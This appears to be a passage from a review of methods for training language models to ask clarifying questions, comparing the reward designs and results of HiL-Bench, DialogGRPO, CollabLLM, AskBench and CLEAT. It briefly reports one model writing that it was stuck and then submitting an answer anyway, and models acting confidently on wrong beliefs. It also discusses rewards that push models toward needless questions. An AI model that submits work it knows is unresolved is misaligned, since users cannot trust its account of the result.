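Suppose a question has three meanings, and a direct answer satisfies one user in three. A clarifying question that leads two of the three to the right answer scores 2/3 instead of 1/3, so the model learns to ask. If the question has only one meaning and the model knows the answer, both options score 1, and the tie-break teaches the model to answer directly. This prevents questions that bring no benefit, but even a slight improvement in the score is enough to justify asking.

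The researchers trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. Compared with training on preferences between single replies, their method improved the F1 score of the final answers by 4% to 5% and the accuracy of decisions about whether to ask by 3%.

This supports the idea that looking further ahead makes questions more attractive, but the gains are modest and all the preferences came from simulated users. The experiment doesn't show that single-reply ratings caused commercial models to ask so rarely. Zhang, Knox and Choi call that explanation speculation, and Herlihy and colleagues call it a conjecture. The latter also found that GPT-4 usually answered directly however incomplete the request was, which fits the explanation but would fit others too.

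A stronger test, which neither paper ran, would train two copies of a model, one on ratings from people who saw only a single reply and the other on ratings from people who also saw the rest of the conversation. It would then compare how often each copy asks questions about complete and incomplete requests.

Other evidence suggests that rating single replies isn't the whole explanation. Trinh and colleagues used a model to classify over 3,600 failed attempts at HiL-Bench tasks. On the database tasks, 76% to 89% of the reasoning failures by two GPT models came from acting confidently on wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 more often wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Single-reply ratings could explain why a model that detects a gap doesn't ask about it, but they explain less well why a model fails to detect the gap. The researchers also blame ordinary benchmarks, which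 supply complete instructions and reward agents for finishing without help.

Chat models also differ in how reluctant they are to ask. On a small set of vague tasks for agents, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B asked on 65%, GPT-4.1 on 18% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12%. None of the three asked on any of the clear tasks. Qwen's higher rate suggests that training a model as a chat assistant doesn't necessarily make it reluctant to ask.

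### Five ways to train a model to ask

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher score, called a reward. Trinh and colleagues trained a model this way on HiL-Bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues developed a related method, DialogGRPO, alongside VagueBench. Wu, Galley and colleagues published CollabLLM in 2025. Zhao and colleagues trained models for their test, AskBench, and *CLEAT* appeared in October 2026.

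The table shows how often models asked before and after training. The CollabLLM figures come from a comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

| Method and model | Asks on incomplete requests, before / after | Asks on complete requests, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench reward, Qwen3 32B | not reported | not tested |
| DialogGRPO, Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0% / 91.2% | 1.6% / 5.2% |
| CollabLLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% / 4.4% | not reported |
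| AskBench reward, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.7% / 94.1% | 0% / 37.5% |
| CLEAT, Qwen3-4B | not reported / 85.6% | not reported / at least 16% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because they use different models and test sets. DialogGRPO and CollabLLM were tested on VagueBench's fully vague queries, while the models from AskBench and CLEAT were tested on IN3, a collection of vague and clear tasks for agents.

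### HiL-Bench: a price for each question

Trinh and colleagues reward each question separately instead of using Ask-F1 as the reward, because a single score at the end of a long task gives a model little guidance about which questions were good. A question about a planted obstacle earns 0.3, while an irrelevant question, or a repeated one about an obstacle already cleared, loses 0.1. Penalizing these repeats corrects a flaw in Ask-F1, which counts them as relevant.

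If q is the chance that a question is relevant, the expected reward for asking it is

0.3q − 0.1(1 − q) = 0.4q − 0.1,

which is positive when q is above 25%. At the end of the task the agent also earns the share of obstacles it found. In a task with N obstacles, each new one adds 1/N to that share, so asking pays when

q > 0.1 / (0.4 + 1/N).

The threshold is then 14% with three obstacles, 15% with four and 17% with five, so the reward favours asking even when the agent has only a fairly slight suspicion. An agent that finds all four obstacles in a task earns 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, and would have to ask 22 irrelevant questions to lose all of it. But the reward penalises extreme questioning. The agent described earlier, which found four of five obstacles with fifty questions, would end with 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, while an agent that asked nothing would get zero.

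Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B separately on database and software work, using 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing in each domain. Precision and recall both rose, and so did the share of tasks solved, even though the reward didn't include solving them. Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. That is plausible, because simply asking more would normally lower precision. But 30 tasks per domain is a small test, and annotators planted the obstacles in both domains by the same rules.

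The main risk is over-asking on complete requests. Every training task had three to five obstacles, so the model was never trained on one that needed no questions. The reward would deduct 0.1 for each question on such a task, but the model can't learn this without examples. Trinh and colleagues did not test the trained model on complete tasks.

Under-asking is also possible, because a gap with a 10% chance of being real falls below the threshold whatever a miss would cost.

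### DialogGRPO: comparing questions at the same point

When a long dialogue goes well, it is hard to tell which question deserves the credit. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by comparing several questions that the assistant could ask at the same point. They prepare all the comparisons before training:

1. A strong model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions.
2. A simulated user answers each one, and a program records which details the answer reveals.
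3. The process repeats from each new state of the dialogue. If two routes reveal the same details, the program merges them.
4. Each question gets a score for the details it reveals at once and for how well the dialogues that follow it turn out.
5. The model learns to imitate the questions with above-average scores more strongly than the others.

The score for a question that reveals something is

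R = Q + α × min(number of new details, limit).

Q is the average score of several dialogues that continue from that question. Each dialogue's score is the F1 score of its final answer minus a penalty, λ, for every turn. A question that reveals nothing gets the average Q of the questions at that point, minus λ.

For example, suppose α is 0.1 and λ is 0.05, and the assistant is considering three questions about the dinner. "Which town, and what time?" reveals two details and has a Q of 0.70, so it scores 0.90. "What is your budget?" reveals one and has a Q of 0.65, so it scores 0.75. "Do you need parking?" reveals none and has a Q of 0.675, so it loses 0.05 and scores 0.625. The method subtracts the average of the three scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1.26, −0.07 and −1.19. It then weights each question by e^(advantage/β). With β at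 1, the question about town and time gets more than eleven times as much weight in training as the one about parking.

Both parts of the score help. On the fully vague queries, removing Q lowered the F1 score of the final answers from 0.67 to 0.60. Removing the immediate bonus had little effect on the answers but lowered the number of details recovered per question.

Zhang and colleagues say that comparing questions also teaches a model not to ask when every possible question would reveal little. Their equations don't seem to do this, because they compare questions only with each other, not with the choice to answer. If all the questions are equally useless, each has an advantage of zero and a weight of 1, so the model still learns to imitate them. The model's low ask rate on complete queries probably comes from example dialogues that end in an answer. The version that only imitated the best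 dialogues, without comparing questions, asked on 6.4% of complete queries, only slightly more often than the full method.

This restraint may not extend to other kinds of request. The researchers also trained a second model, Gemma3-27B, which asked on 34% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA and had an F1 score of 45% for choosing between asking and answering. It seems to ask needlessly on about 26% of the clear questions, estimated the same way as the Qwen model's false-alarm rate.

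If λ were too high, DialogGRPO could also train the model to stop asking while useful details were still missing. The researchers acknowledge that these settings control how often the model asks, and advise developers to adjust them to the application. They also warn that training a model to draw out information could lead it to collect personal details it doesn't need, and recommend limiting what it may ask for and giving users a clear option to decline.

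### CollabLLM: rewarding what happens later

Like Zhang, Knox and Choi's method, CollabLLM rewards a reply based on how the rest of the conversation turns out, but over more turns. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation. The measure of success depends on the task, such as editing documents, writing code or solving mathematics problems.

CollabLLM does not directly reward asking. A question increases the reward only if it improves the later conversation. The model could learn to ask too little if the simulated user readily corrects wrong drafts, because guessing then works nearly as well as asking. It could learn to ask too much if the simulated user answers everything without complaint and the reward penalizes extra turns too lightly.

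On VagueBench, Zhang and colleagues found that the released CollabLLM model asked only slightly more often than its untrained counterpart. The same Llama model trained with DialogGRPO asked on 82% of the fully vague queries. However, the DialogGRPO training used queries from the same source as the test, while CollabLLM's training tasks were quite different. *CLEAT* gives a fairer comparison by applying CollabLLM's kind of reward to its own model and training tasks. With that reward, the model chose correctly between asking and answering on 68% of IN3 tasks, compared with 66% before training and 84% when trained with CLEAT. Both comparisons come from researchers with a competing method, and neither reports how often CollabLLM asks when a request is complete.

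### AskBench: a penalty for answering early

Zhao and colleagues had a model remove or blur important details in mathematics and medicine exam questions, then list what it had removed. During training, a larger model used this list to judge each turn.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks, but about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the items on the list | 0.8 |
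| Asks about every item on the list | 1.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Still asks on the last turn | −2.0 |

This reward favours asking much more strongly than HiL-Bench's does. Before the last turn, even a useless question scores 1.2 points more than an answer, whether or not the answer is right. The reward therefore encourages the model to ask even when there is little sign that information is missing. As written, it also gives credit again if the model repeats a question about an item it has already covered.

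Training raised the model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33% to 62%, and the share of answers it gave only after collecting every missing detail from 21% to 68%. In 3% of cases, up from 0.3%, it asked an unnecessary question after learning everything, so the incentive to repeat questions did little harm here.

Some of the gain in accuracy may have nothing to do with asking. A companion model was trained with the same kind of reward to correct false claims in questions. It scored 99% on complete questions from one medical exam collection, compared with 65% for the untrained model and 94% for the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small model is unlikely to improve that much by learning when to challenge a user, so the training may have taught it something about the exam questions.

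After training, the model also asked more often on IN3's clear tasks, where no question was needed. The published rates fit a sample of about 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones. If those were the sample sizes, the model asked on 11 vague tasks before training and 16 afterwards, and on none of the clear tasks before training and three afterwards. With the correction for rates of 0% used earlier, its d′ fell from 1.9 to 1.7 and its criterion, c, fell from 0.6 to −0.5. These numbers are rough because there are so few tasks, but they suggest that training made the model more likely to ask and no better at telling when a question was needed.

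The trained model makes the right choice more often than the untrained one only if more than 56% of requests are vague. If a share s of requests is vague, the untrained model chooses correctly on 0.647s + (1 − s) of all requests and the trained one on 0.941s + 0.625(1 − s). Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and treat needless questions as a secondary efficiency issue that developers can tune.

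### CLEAT: comparing asking with not asking

A good result after a question doesn't prove that the question helped, since the agent might have done as well without it. *CLEAT* measures the difference directly. At a given point in a task, the method works like this:

1. A fixed model lists up to six pieces of information that might be missing.
2. The agent finishes the task twice without being made to ask anything, though it may still ask of its own accord.
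3. From the same starting point and with the same simulated user, it finishes the task twice after a question that looks promising, and once after another question from the list.
4. The value of each question is the average result after asking it minus the average result without it.
5. The agent learns from the results. A small separate model, the controller, learns to predict a question's value without running the comparison.

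Once trained, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Suppose the dinner agent scores 0.6 and 0.8 without a required question, and 0.9 and 1.0 after asking about the town. Its average rises from 0.70 to 0.95, so the question is worth 0.25. If the agent scores 0.65 after asking about parking, that question is worth −0.05 and the agent shouldn't ask it.

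This is close to the value of information described earlier, but that calculation assumes the assistant makes the best use of an answer, whereas CLEAT measures what this particular agent does with it. The result therefore already includes u, the chance of using an answer properly. A question's value can rise as the agent gets better at using answers and fall as it gets better at managing without them, so the researchers keep updating the controller. When they stopped updating it during training, average scores dropped on all six tests.

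A single comparison is very noisy. If each run is equally likely to succeed or fail, the difference between two pairs of runs has a standard error of 0.5, as large as the effect of most questions. The controller therefore has to average over many tasks. Training could use up to 120 rounds of 16 situations each, or about 9,600 runs.

CLEAT raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a simulated travel task from 27% to 64%. It chose which questions to try during training by their predicted value. When the researchers used estimated information gain instead, the travel score was 61%, and success on airline tasks dropped from 35% to 23%. This supports the earlier argument that an informative answer isn't necessarily useful.

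On AskBench's incomplete questions, CLEAT collected every missing detail in only 35% of cases, up from 24% before training. The AskBench model did far better here, but its reward gives credit for each listed detail, while CLEAT's depends more on the outcome. When the reward depends on the outcome, an agent that can't use answers well gains little from asking and may learn not to ask, even when the missing detail matters to the user.

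The paper doesn't report how often CLEAT asked needlessly on IN3's complete tasks, but its other figures imply a rate of at least 16%. CLEAT asked on 85.6% of the incomplete tasks and made the right choice on 83.95% of all tasks. Since the overall figure is an average of the two kinds, CLEAT must have been right on fewer than 83.95% of the complete ones.

One likely cause is that asking questions has no penalty unless a benchmark sets one. Without a penalty, the agent should ask whenever it expects even a small improvement. On AskBench and IN3, the training score also includes whether the agent met the listed requirements, so a question about a listed detail can earn credit even if it hardly changes the answer.

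### One exchange rate for a memo and a prescription

Each of these rewards sets how much a missed gap counts relative to an unnecessary question. In a HiL-Bench task with four obstacles, finding one more obstacle adds 0.55 to the reward, as much as avoiding five and a half irrelevant questions. That weighting may suit HiL-Bench, where missing any obstacle makes the whole task fail, but it doesn't suit every request.

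The examples from the section on calculating a question's worth show the problem. For each one, the table compares the cost rule's threshold with the HiL-Bench reward's 15% threshold.

| Missing detail | Chance that the default is wrong | Asking pays above | A model with a 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font of a memo | 30% | never | asks |
| Time of a dinner for eight | 40% | 3.5% | asks |
| Medicine that interacts with ibuprofen | 2% | 0.1% | does not ask |

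The model would waste the user's time by asking about the font and fail to ask about the medicine, where a question could prevent serious harm. Its threshold would have to rise above 30% to stop the font question, and lowering it enough to trigger the medicine question would produce needless questions about nearly everything else. DialogGRPO and AskBench have a similar weakness because they weight all details equally, so a nut allergy counts no more than a seating preference.

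Developers can weight each hidden detail in the reward by the harm of missing it, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* does when it scores final descriptions. *CLEAT* allows a separate penalty for each question, although its benchmarks seldom supply one. Berant and colleagues instead include the penalty for a question in the model's input, so that one model can learn several thresholds for asking. A developer can then change how often the model asks without retraining it.

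However, asking takes the same half-minute for the ibuprofen request as for the memo, while the potential harm from a wrong default differs. A model trained this way would also need to estimate that harm before the user said whether they took naproxen.
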